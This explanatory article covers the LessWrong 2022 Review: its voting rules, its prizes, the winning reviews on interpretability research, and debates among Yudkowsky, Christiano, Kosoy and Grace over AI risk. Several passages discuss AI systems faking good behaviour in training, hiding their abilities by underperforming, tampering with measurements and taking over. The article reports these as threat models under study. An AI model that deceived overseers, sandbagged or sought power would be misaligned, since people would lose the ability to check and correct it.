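# The LessWrong 2022 Review: its prizes, its top-ranked posts and the "Best of LessWrong" collection

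## How the 2022 Review chose its winners

In the LessWrong 2022 Review, users of LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and on risks from artificial intelligence, reviewed and ranked the forum's posts from 2022. The Review ran from December 2023 to the end of January 2024. Each post with a positive score in the final vote received a rank, and the top 50 posts earned a place in an illustrated web collection, "Best of LessWrong". The Review also awarded cash prizes for 31 written reviews, though two of the winning reviewers received no prize money because they had already been paid for writing reviews.

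LessWrong dates from 2009 and is run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The forum's own entry on the organisation, LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), gives its mission as building infrastructure for people who are helping humanity's long-term future. Day to day, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total for a post or its author is called karma.

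Karma mostly reflects what readers thought of a post when it was new. The Annual Review has them reassess posts after the excitement has faded, so a post must be at least a year old to enter. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the announcement that opened the process, Oliver Habryka (2023) contrasted the review with the everyday pull of fads and social approval, and suggested that voters ask of each post, "did this actually help me think better?" The LessWrong team's page about the Annual Review likens it to peer review, though journals choose their reviewers and consult them before publication, while the Annual Review relies on volunteers a year or two afterwards.

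### From 5,330 posts to 161

The first phase, from 4 to 17 December 2023, was a preliminary vote on any post from 2022. A post needed two votes to advance, but in the comments under Habryka's announcement, the organisers disagreed about whether negative votes should count. One argued that a negative vote is good evidence that a post deserves a review, because somebody went out of their way to object to it. Another replied that plenty of posts are bad and nobody can review them all. The software then required two positive votes, and the organiser who wanted negative votes to count planned to change it.

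The reviewing phase came next and lasted four weeks, from 17 December to 14 January. A review is a comment that evaluates, in hindsight, what a post added, whether its claims hold up, and whether anyone could test a part of it. One review was enough to put a post on the final ballot. The organisers encouraged authors to review their own posts.

Habryka had planned the final vote for 14 to 28 January. According to his *Vote in the LessWrong review!* (2024), it ran from the 15th to the end of the month. The voting page showed each post with its reviews so that voters would at least skim the arguments before scoring it. It also put the posts a voter had already given karma at the top of that voter's list.

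Ben Pace (2024), in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, published how many posts survived each step.

| Stage | Posts | What a post needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 5,330 | nothing further |
| Nominated | 579 | a preliminary vote |
| Open to review | 363 | two preliminary votes |
| Final vote | 168 | one written review |
| Ranked in the results | 161 | a positive total |

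*The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase* (RobertM, 2023), posted on 22 December, gives a different figure for nominations: 339 posts, against 291 the year before. But *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (Raemon, 2023) gives 452 for that earlier year. So the December figures must cover a narrower set in both years, most likely the posts that had cleared the two-vote bar. That would make 339 an early version of Pace's 363. *The 2021 Review Phase* (2023) records that Raemon, another member of the team, recalculated the preliminary totals partway through that Review and thought it fine to do so once a year. A recalculation during the 2022 Review may have added the other 24 posts, but this is a guess.

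Most eliminations happened before the final vote. Of the 363 posts open to review, 195 dropped out because nobody reviewed them. The other 168 went on the ballot, and only seven of those were eliminated for failing to finish above zero.

The reviews were also thinly spread. Pace counted 227 of them. If each of the 168 finalists had at least one, then at most 59 had more than one and at least 109 had exactly one, possibly written by the post's own author.

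### What a vote cost

Voters could score a post 1 for "good", 4 for "quite important" or 9 for "extremely important", and could also give negative scores. Each voter had a budget of 500 points. A score of 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45.

The number of points each vote takes comes from quadratic voting, which Ben Pace proposed for the first Annual Review in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019). He reasoned that if every vote took the same number of points, voters would do best by putting all their votes on one favourite, and the result would show nothing about how they saw the other posts. Under quadratic voting, each further vote on the same post takes more points than the last. The first takes 1 point, the second takes 2, and the nth takes n. Voters keep adding votes to a post until the next one takes more points than it is worth to them, so the number they cast is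 a rough measure of how much they care.

A score of n uses 1 + 2 + … + n points, or n(n+1)/2, so a 4 uses 10 points and a 9 uses 45.

A voter who thinks ten posts were extremely important and five quite important would use exactly the 500-point budget. The ten 9s take 450 points and the five 4s take 50. If a voter gives twenty 9s, which take 900 points, the system accepts the ballot but shrinks every score on it. Each 9 counts as 5 if scores shrink in the same ratio as the overspend, 500 to 900, or as about 6.6 if they shrink until the ballot would use 500 points. Under either rule, Habryka let voters choose between giving many posts the top score, with each counting for less, and giving fewer high scores so that each 9 kept its full value.

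Higher scores use more points per unit of influence. A 9 uses five, a 4 uses two and a half, and a 1 uses one. A voter who gives a 1 to each of a hundred posts can therefore move the totals by 100 using 100 points, while a voter who gives ten 9s and five 4s moves them by 110 using 500.

### Who voted, and how much they counted

Pace reported 333 voters and 5,007 votes, up from 238 voters and 2,870 votes in the previous Review. The first Review had 59 voters, and only users with at least 1,000 karma could take part. Eligibility for the 2022 Review depended on account age instead. Habryka gave the cut-off as January 2022 in the announcement and as 2021 in the January post. January 2022 is probably right, because the next Review also admitted accounts created before the year under review.

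Voters cast an average of 15 votes each on a ballot of 168 posts, so the typical participant voted on about one finalist in eleven. Since a post's score is a sum and not an average, its rank depends on how many voters had read it as well as on what they thought of it. The ballot was sorted by past karma votes, which probably also favored widely read posts.

Established users cast most of the votes. The 121 voters with 1,000 or more karma made up 36% of voters and cast 2,801 votes, or 56% of the total. The 24 with over 10,000 karma cast 816 of those, an average of 34 each.

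The published order almost certainly also gave extra weight to votes from users with 1,000 or more karma, although Pace does not address this in the results. Before the vote, Habryka wrote only that the team would weight these users more highly when putting together collections. A year later, Raemon (2025) wrote in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* that the team had given these users' votes triple weight in past years. The 2021 results support this. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, Raemon (2023) awarded prizes by a score that used the same triple weight, and the winners came in the same order as in the published list, apart from a few posts that Raemon left out. The same team produced the 2022 list a year later and is unlikely to have changed the method.

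Users with 1,000 or more karma cast 56% of the votes, but with that weight they would have held about 79% of the influence. Counting each of their 2,801 votes three times gives 8,403, against 2,206 from everyone else. This assumes that both groups gave similar scores on average, which the published totals don't show. If they did, the ranking mainly reflects the judgement of some 120 people who already had standing on the forum.

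Raemon dropped the threefold rule for the next Review. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024), Raemon's announcement of it, called the jump at 1,000 karma an "arbitrary cliff". Raemon thought it gave too much power to people who had only just crossed the line, and too little to those who had been around far longer and shown good judgement. Because karma is a messy indicator, Raemon also did not want to give very much power to the people at the top. Raemon's first idea was to add one to the multiplier with each doubling of karma, giving 2 at 1,000 karma, 3 at 2,000 and 4 at 4,000.

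LessWrong already let users cast a "strong" karma vote whose strength grows with their own karma, and Raemon multiplied each Review vote by that strength. Users reach about 6 fairly quickly, most long-standing ones are at 8 or 9, and a few reach 14. RobertM (2026) kept this weighting in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. It removes the old rule's sudden jump in voting weight, but votes are still far from equal. A user at 14 now has more than twice the weight of one at 6, whereas under the old rule users with 1,000 and 50,000 karma counted the same.

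### Objections to the rules

When Pace first proposed quadratic voting, a commenter versed in voting methods was sceptical. The commenter argued that the mathematics assumes individuals vote strategically, but people mostly do so when there are factions, and quadratic voting resists a coordinated faction no better than other methods do. After trying to think of something better, the commenter changed their mind and called the Review "nearly the ideal use case", with engaged voters who largely respect one another and have little factional feeling.

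By 2022, readers may have been divided between those who came for posts about AI and those who came for the rest. In a comment on RobertM's post, one user warned that a single ranking gave each group a reason to vote down all of the other's posts. A voter could use 168 points, a third of the budget, to give +1 to every post of one kind and −1 to every post of the other, which would shift the difference in score between any such pair by two. One ballot like that would have little effect, as the average finalist received about 30 votes, some of them 9s, but a few dozen would have a noticeable one. A member of the team conceded that the worry was a reason to split the prizes by subject.

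Another complaint, from a user in a later year, was that even a negative review counts as the single review a post needs to get on the ballot. Someone who writes the first review of a post they think is bad therefore helps it advance. They could wait for an admirer to review it first, but they might have to keep checking for weeks. The user proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it would not count towards entry. An organiser agreed that there was a problem and added that any new review also moves the post up the front page, where people who liked it will see it and vote for it. The organiser was unsure that this needed solving.

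Judging by the numbers for 2022, weak posts did not seem to gain much from the loophole. A place on the ballot almost guaranteed a place in the published list, but reaching the top 50 still meant finishing ahead of 118 other posts. The more likely harm is that some criticism went unwritten, though nobody can say how much. From the following Review onwards, critics got some recognition, because Raemon arranged for any review with at least 10 karma to appear beside a winning post in the collection.

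Another user objected to the size of the budget, arguing that 500 points is more than most people can spend honestly, so only very active readers use it all, and they end up with more say. A casual voter could catch up by inflating 1s into 4s and 4s into 9s, but probably won't bother. The turnout figures lend this some support. In 2022, voters with less than 1,000 karma cast about ten votes each, and those with more cast about 23. A voter who casts ten 4s uses 100 points and adds 40 to the totals, while one who casts ten 9s and five 4s uses all 500 and adds 110. If the second voter is also an established user whose votes count three times, they add 330.

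A smaller budget would narrow that gap, but it would also force the people who had read the most to say less about what they had read. Some of the gap would remain under any budget, because a person who has read ten of the posts can't usefully score fifty.

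## The cash prizes and the reviews that won them

Of the 227 reviews, the organisers awarded $200 each to 7, $100 each to 6 and $50 each to 18. The listed prizes total $2,900, or at most $2,800 without the two paid reviewers. Pace wrote in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* that he listed those two anyway because their reviews were so good. He listed no cash prizes for post authors, although the previous Review had given authors far more than reviewers.

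The team had not settled the prize amounts when the reviewing phase began. In the review-phase instalment of *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, RobertM promised only something similar to the year before. He also repeated that year's advice to reviewers, which was to tell voters something new, such as a fact or a rebuttal of a key argument, and to describe two specific occasions when a post had helped them instead of just saying that it had helped a lot. The team also liked suggestions for improving a post, thoughts on how several posts fit together, and brevity.

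Habryka gave out the first 19 prizes, worth $1,750, about two months before Pace announced the full list.

| Prize | Reviewer | Post reviewed | Own post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Buck Shlegeris | Causal Scrubbing | yes |
| $200 | ambigram | Meadow Theory | no |
| $200 | Logan Strohl | the Naturalism sequence | yes |
| $200 | porby | a forecast of strong general AI | yes |
| $100 | Lee Sharkey | an interim report on sparse autoencoders | yes |
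| $100 | Writer | Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems | no |
| $100 | Neel Nanda | Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small | no |
| $100 | janus | Simulators | yes |
| $50 | Davidmanheim | It's Probably Not Lithium | no |
| $50 | Vika | DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments | yes |
| $50 | TurnTrout (Alex Turner) | Simulators | no |
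| $50 | Jan Kulveit | Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome | no |
| $50 | Alex Altair | the Naturalism sequence | no |
| $50 | Neel Nanda | A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability | yes |
| $50 | Screwtape | Sazen | no |
| $50 | eukaryote | Fiber arts, mysterious dodecahedrons, and waiting on "Eureka!" | yes |
| $50 | L Rudolf L | Review: Amusing Ourselves to Death | yes |
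| $50 | Vika | Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1 | yes |
| $50 | Duncan Sabien | Here's the exit | no |

If those 19 kept their amounts, the second round had three prizes of $200, two of $100 and seven of $50, or $1,150 in all.

Eleven of the first 19 reviews were about AI posts. The other eight won two of the four top prizes. One of those went to ambigram, who said "Meadow Theory" had led them to treat discomfort as something they could manage rather than something that happened to them. That is very close to the "concrete use" the team had asked for. Duncan Sabien won $50 for a hostile review of "Here's the exit", complaining that readers had to take its few insights along with a lot of projection and manipulation. The post is not among the 161 that finished with a positive score.

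Ten of the 19 prize-winning reviews were self-reviews, and they won $1,050 of the $1,750 in prize money. Authors usually know best what came of their posts, but they also have the most reason to overpraise them. Some of the winners criticized their own posts instead.

### Causal Scrubbing

Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He and his co-authors wanted a way to check explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Such an explanation specifies certain parts of a network and what information each one passes on. In causal scrubbing, wherever the explanation implies that a different input would make no difference to some part, the researcher replaces that part's activity with its activity on such an input. The researcher makes all these replacements at once and measures how much of the network's performance survives. Performance should stay nearly intact if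 the explanation is correct and complete, but it falls if the explanation has missed something that matters, because the replacements scramble what was missed.

Redwood tried this on induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, they make the model more likely to predict "Potter" when "Harry" comes up again. According to one reader's notes on the method, *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, Redwood's first hypothesis about these heads accounted for only 35% of the performance of a small two-layer model. The researchers then made the hypothesis more complex, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, and it accounted for 86%.

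In his review, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour somebody has explained. But the explanations scored badly, and a few months later Redwood gave up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Shlegeris was glad it had stopped and wished it had never started. Few others had taken up the method, and he guessed this was partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes researchers' explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He advised interpretability researchers to judge their techniques by results on a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that humans rely on.

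A commenter thought he was underselling causal scrubbing and listed several uses on small models, including a check of earlier work on modular arithmetic, which held up quite well. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) had also tested the method on artificial causal networks with known answers. The method could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong a false one was, but the tests also revealed limitations.

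So Shlegeris had good reason for his view of the method. His pessimism about interpretability is harder to assess. Low scores could mean that large networks have no explanation a person could follow, or that researchers had not yet found one. The increase from 35% to 86% gives some support to the second reading, but it came from a tiny model and required a messier hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

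Sharkey, who won $100, was more optimistic about the same field. He had written his interim report at Conjecture, an AI safety company, about a problem that makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time, which is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is probably due to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons.

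A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds the first network's activity from a few of them at a time. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_N|), where each c is the amount of one feature in the mix and λ sets how strongly the penalty favours using few features.

Looking back, Sharkey guessed that the report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Two groups had used the method or something close to it in 2023, one under his supervision and one at Anthropic. He thought this partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, which had attracted criticism. His range is very wide, but even four months is modest for a method that two groups had adopted within a year.

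Sharkey wrote that he had mistakenly divided the penalty by N, the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary's size halved the penalty on each coefficient. Larger dictionaries need a stronger penalty if the number of real features stays the same, and the error made good settings harder to find. He also suspected that the penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate how strongly each feature is present. A commenter worked out why, using a single feature whose true value is 2. If the autoencoder's estimate is x, its loss is (2 − x)² + x, which is smallest at x = 1.5. The commenter had believed this kind of penalty was exactly right for this task, and thanked Sharkey for the correction.

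He also regretted including the report's estimate, given with many caveats, that a language model of width 256 might hold over 100,000 features, because he felt that people had read too much into it. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the team looked at a layer of a much smaller model, of width 16, and very tentatively put the count between 512 and 1,024. That is 32 to 64 features for each unit of width, against about 390 in the original estimate. The models are too different for a proper comparison, but the gap suggests he was right to regret including the estimate.

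Sharkey predicted that sparse autoencoders would be central to the field for the foreseeable future. They were for a while, but interest peaked in 2024 and then fell. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, one of the Causal Scrubbing authors calls them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, though they hadn't helped him in his own research. Sharkey was lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), written with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. In June 2025, he discussed a different approach in episode *41* of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. It splits up a network's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces, instead of its activity on particular inputs. His review had already hinted at a reason to look beyond autoencoders, which find features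 that are easy to separate but may not be the ones the network relies on.

### A forecast of general AI by about 2030

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, by the pseudonymous author porby, put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 2030. Part of the argument was that GPT-3 could already do a striking amount with a limited design, which suggested that much better designs might not be far off. A single run of GPT-3 takes a fixed amount of computation however hard the question is, and the model has no learned memory of its internal state from earlier runs. These limits are partly why it could not divide large numbers in one go.

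This self-review won $200. In a comment under the post, porby reported no noticeable change in the forecast, since GPT-4 had been roughly as expected, and added that it would be surprising "if GPT-5 eats us". After further research, porby edited the comment to put the danger by any given date slightly lower than before. The expected arrival date stayed the same, although people often treat short timelines and high danger as one opinion.

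porby also rewrote the essay in May 2023 for a competition run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, narrowing it to timelines and adding a long section that the public version blacks out. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and ate nobody. Developers have also got around the one-run limit by letting models write out long chains of working before they answer, which fits the argument well. The forecast itself still has years to run, and the verdict will depend on definitions. When a commenter remarked that porby had defined AGI in a particular way that no model of the time matched, porby agreed.

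### Simulators

Two reviews of "Simulators" won first-round prizes, $100 for janus's and $50 for a hostile one by Turner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined an agent that pursues a goal unprompted, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In September 2022, just before ChatGPT, janus argued that GPT was instead a simulator. It learns to continue text, so it will continue a lecture like a lecturer and a quarrel like someone quarrelling. Janus called these characters simulacra and argued that asking what GPT wants confuses them with the simulator.

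In a review, janus wrote that most of this was obvious and uncontroversial, but that the post had been useful because it pointed these things out to people who had missed them and gave everyone else words for them. Turner thought the words were worse than useless. He complained that if somebody asks why GPT-4 wrote a sentence, the answer "it was simulating someone who would say that" explains almost nothing but leaves people feeling that they understand. He did credit janus with showing how inaccurate the earlier talk of agents and oracles had been.

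Turner also cited evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". He took this as evidence against a hidden intelligence behind the text, because such an intelligence should remember the fact in both directions. The argument is weak. One commenter pointed out that people have the same trouble, since they find it easier to recall what a foreign word means than to produce the word from its meaning. Another doubted that janus had ever claimed there was a hidden intelligence.

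Habryka made a stronger case against the post in a review that is not among the first 19 winners. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying. Predicting a text can take abilities that its writer never needed, so re-enacting the writer would not be enough.

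Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He said that "simulator" was perhaps a poor choice of word, but that janus had described the most surprising development in AI for years. Another commenter defended the word, arguing that the text changes step by step and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state of the text to the next, so nobody has to believe that GPT models the writer's mind. Habryka objected that the label would then fit almost any step-by-step system, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and would be useless for making predictions. The commenter answered that AlphaZero lacks GPT's flexibility, since it would not start playing like Magnus Carlsen if shown the first 20 moves of one of his games.

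That answer seems right. Language models do continue in the style of whatever text they are given, and the label is a handy reminder of that. But the label describes behaviour and leaves open how the model works inside, which is much less than some readers took from the post. It is also a better fit for a model trained only to predict text than for one later trained as an assistant.

The criticism did not become as well known as the post. Nearly two years after "Simulators" appeared, the essay *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* asserted that nobody seemed to have disagreed with the post. A commenter pointed out that Habryka and Turner had, directly below the post.

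### Paying for reviews

Raemon described this sort of neglect in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. A reviewer might get some attention at first, but people who followed a link to the reviewed post years later were unlikely to find the review. Raemon thought this left too little reason to write a careful review, and called the cash prizes a patch.

For each of the first two Reviews, covering 2018 and 2019, the team offered $2,000 to authors and up to $2,000 to reviewers. For the second Review, the organiser deliberately paid more per unit of effort for reviews than for posts, because reviewing looked unglamorous. The organiser especially wanted reviewers to check facts, but counted only two or three who had. One reviewer of that year's fourth-ranked post, about the book *The Secret of Our Success*, objected that it relied on cherry-picked anecdotes, some of which did not stand up to scrutiny. Nobody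 rebutted this. Some voters agreed with parts of the criticism but backed the post anyway, because they valued its way of looking at the world.

By the 2021 Review, the sums had grown considerably. Raemon's *Prizes for the 2021 Review* lists $16,300 for 34 authors, in tiers of $800, $600, $400 and $100 per post. Holden Karnofsky declined $1,000 of it to avoid a conflict of interest. Votes largely set the order, but Raemon made the final decisions. Raemon admitted to not really understanding "infra-Bayesian physicalism" but gave $100 to a paper on it that had fallen below the cutoff. Raemon wanted the prizes to be much larger, and said they would have been before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded AI safety and related causes. Raemon was less sure how much the money meant to authors whose employers already paid them to write.

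The 2021 Review paid reviewers better than the 2022 Review did. In *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Raemon reported $4,425 in awards so far, aimed to give at least $50 to $100 to any review that showed some effort, and offered $500 or more for an in-depth review of a highly placed post. The 2022 organisers gave prizes to roughly one review in seven, and no prize exceeded $200.

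The comments under *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* show a benefit and a drawback of paying for reviews. A student without a job wrote that $100 for a couple of hours' work was "a pretty big deal". Daniel Kokotajlo, whose post on computing power had received two of the featured reviews, felt honoured that people had written and upvoted them, but was dismayed to see them on the list. His reaction suggests that readers may take a prize to mean the organisers judged a criticism correct, even if they meant only that it was worth reading.

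It is hard to tell whether the prize money led to more reviews. The awards to reviewers fell by at least a third between the 2021 and 2022 Reviews, while the number of reviews rose from 209 to 227. But the number of voters rose faster, so reviews per ten voters fell from about nine to about seven. The team had not announced the amounts in advance, so reviewers are unlikely to have responded to the cut.

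Raemon offered no cash for reviews in the 2023 Review, instead displaying well-received ones beside the winning posts and appealing to members' sense of duty. In the announcement, Raemon asked even busy members to write two short reviews while nominating posts and three more informative ones afterwards, and offered a metaphorical "I voted" sticker.

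## The highest-ranked posts and their arguments about AI

Eight of the ten highest-ranked posts are about AI. The order below comes from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, and the last column from the list RobertM published in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* just after nominations closed.

| Rank | Post | Author | Place after nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1 |
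| 2 | MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2 |
| 3 | Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | Paul Christiano | 4 |
| 4 | Let's think about slowing down AI | Katja Grace | 9 |
| 5 | Reward is not the optimization target | Alex Turner | 5 |
| 6 | Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 6 |
| 7 | It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World | gwern | 10 |
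| 8 | Staring into the abyss as a core life skill | Ben Kuhn | 11 |
| 9 | You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring | John Wentworth | 7 |
| 10 | Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover | Ajeya Cotra | below 20 |

Of the AI posts, gwern's is a short story, and "Six Dimensions" is a checklist for judging whether an organisation is fit to build AGI. The other six concern three disputes.

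### Whether anyone can solve alignment in time

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosts a copy of "AGI Ruin" with a newer preface. He would settle for a powerful AI that could do something useful enough with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in about six months, but he didn't expect anyone to work out the textbook's contents in time.

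He starts by claiming that developers get only one try, because once an AI is able to kill everyone, a serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it. So, he argues, developers have to train the AI while it is still too weak to be dangerous, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations it has never met.

Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour. He argued that training corrects false beliefs about the world, because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing corrects a goal that only looks right on the training examples. His main evidence was that evolution selected humans purely for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

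He also didn't think a careful developer could just decline to build dangerous AI. He estimated that within two years of one group being able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. The careful developer would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal" act that stopped all the others. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He didn't recommend this, but used it to show how powerful the AI would need to be, and an AI that powerful would already be dangerous.

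*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) replied with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, and readers often saw him as the optimist in this argument. But he agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and he did not expect governments to respond adequately.

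Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky is probably the most important. He thought Yudkowsky kept switching between two claims, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Christiano accepted only the first, arguing that researchers can produce and study small versions of the failures they fear.

Yudkowsky had already argued that once AIs learn to fake good behaviour, the fakery will hide whatever problems come later. Christiano answered that researchers can study faking early. If they solve it, he said, they can go on to the later problems, and if they don't, everyone dies anyway, so the hidden problems make little difference to the odds of survival.

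Christiano also expected progress to be more gradual. An AI that hid its abilities until it was ready to strike would have to underperform in training, and training selects against that. So before any AI could design the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, others would have done slightly less impressive things, including useful work on alignment. People could check that work, because checking an idea is usually much easier than having it. He preferred animal breeding to evolution as an analogy for training AI. Humans carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, at least up to present human abilities.

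Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, wrote a long reply for the Review, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (Kosoy, 2023). It examined gradual progress using a model that Christiano had used. Suppose AI capability x grows at a rate kx², where k is a constant. Then x = 1/(k(T − t)), which is smooth but goes to infinity at time T. The time left until T is 1/(kx).

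Kosoy suggested that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and a steeper one for AI designed to improve itself. When the second overtakes the first, the growth rate of capability can jump even though capability itself does not. If k is ten times as large on the new curve, progress that would have taken ten more years takes one. Kosoy did not estimate how much steeper the second curve might be, so the argument shows only that the smooth progress Christiano described is not enough to rule out a sudden takeoff.

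Kosoy had a better reply to the point about experiments. Researchers will learn something from them, but nobody knows why neural networks generalise as they do, and an AI that behaves well in nearly every test can still do something irreversible in the one case that matters. Kosoy also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that a rocket designer who has overlooked something is much more likely to see the rocket explode than to find it uses less fuel than expected. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason for more worry, even if no single argument for disaster is conclusive.

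Kosoy sided with Christiano on other points, agreeing that checking is easier than inventing and that Yudkowsky states many things with more confidence than his arguments support. Both critics brought up Yudkowsky's wrong prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

In the comments, Yudkowsky corrected the claim that he thought alignment could be solved on paper. He thought neither theory nor experiments on weak systems would work, and wanted humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence first. When asked how the augmented humans would then solve alignment, he said that any group still needing his hints should augment itself further, an answer another commenter found coy.

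Christiano seems to have been right that AI would do a lot of valuable research before it could overpower anyone. But he also hoped researchers would learn from experiments, and his own timeline would leave them little time to do so. He thought AI would probably go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, not decades, and possibly within months. Kosoy worried that researchers would not learn enough unless they stopped to think.

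### Dying with dignity or slowing down

Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" came out on 1 April 2022. According to a comment he endorsed, the only jokes were the title and the closing suggestion that the post was an April Fool. He thought humanity was going to fail at alignment, and proposed that people aim to help it die "with slightly more dignity".

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, that is log₂(p/(1 − p)), so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 0.1% to about 0.2% is worth one bit, the same as going from 50% to 67%, even though it raises the probability by only about 0.1 percentage points. He wanted people in what he considered a nearly hopeless position to have a goal they could still make progress on.

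For most decisions the change of units makes no difference, because log odds rise whenever the probability does. It matters when someone is unsure how bad the situation is, scores each possibility separately and averages the scores. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the probability of survival is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. A project that adds one bit only in the 50% case raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points, while one that adds a bit only in the 0.1% case raises it by 0.09 points. The first project is the better choice for anyone who simply wants humanity to survive, but the second scores higher, averaging 0.9 bits against 0.1.

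Yudkowsky answered that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five in a row, each with a 40% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 1% chance of existing. This is a good warning about how people behave, but it doesn't show that log odds are the right thing to average. Christiano gave similar advice and also recommended maximising log odds as the more robust policy when the world is hard to predict.

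Many readers accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning about log odds but disliked his tone. One commenter said that the slogan amounted to giving up. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but its author found "dignity" depressing and expected to work less well with that framing. "Outs" are the cards that could still win a losing game. The phrase is more encouraging, but playing for one lucky card is uncomfortably close to the habit Yudkowsky was warning about.

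Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned why the choice had narrowed to these moods. Many people who had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Grace thought they were judging the two projects by very different standards.

She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone clones humans, even in countries that might gain from it. Restraint doesn't always need a treaty, either. People all over the world avoid eating sand because they know it would be bad for them, and if AI is likely to kill its makers, good information might produce much of the restraint needed.

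The usual objection is that someone less careful will build the AI instead. Grace replied with a series of small games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten. Each side does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. One side's expected result is now:

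| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying its rival, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building. More generally, if the chance of doom is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 45%. Joining a rival who is already building is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from holding back until p reaches 90%. When p is between 45% and 90%, the sides can settle on either racing or restraint.

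Grace also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10%. With these payoffs, that level of risk would still produce an arms race. However, the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival, and Grace said the numbers were made up. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Whether the situation is an arms race therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than losing to a rival, and this supports Grace's case because the word "race" leaves that comparison out.

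In a more detailed model, she gave unaligned AI a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leading to a mediocre future, and assumed the rival would put all its effort into speed. The best response was still to put all effort into safety, because half of the safety benefit passed to the rival's AI.

The objections to Grace that seem hardest to answer concern what happens after the pause. Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that restraint by the leading groups only postpones the deadline unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, worried that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would leap ahead when work resumed. A reviewer who ranked Grace's essay among the most important of 2022 worried instead that the arguments that win support for slowing AI, such as lost jobs or copyright, would also count against many technologies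 worth having.

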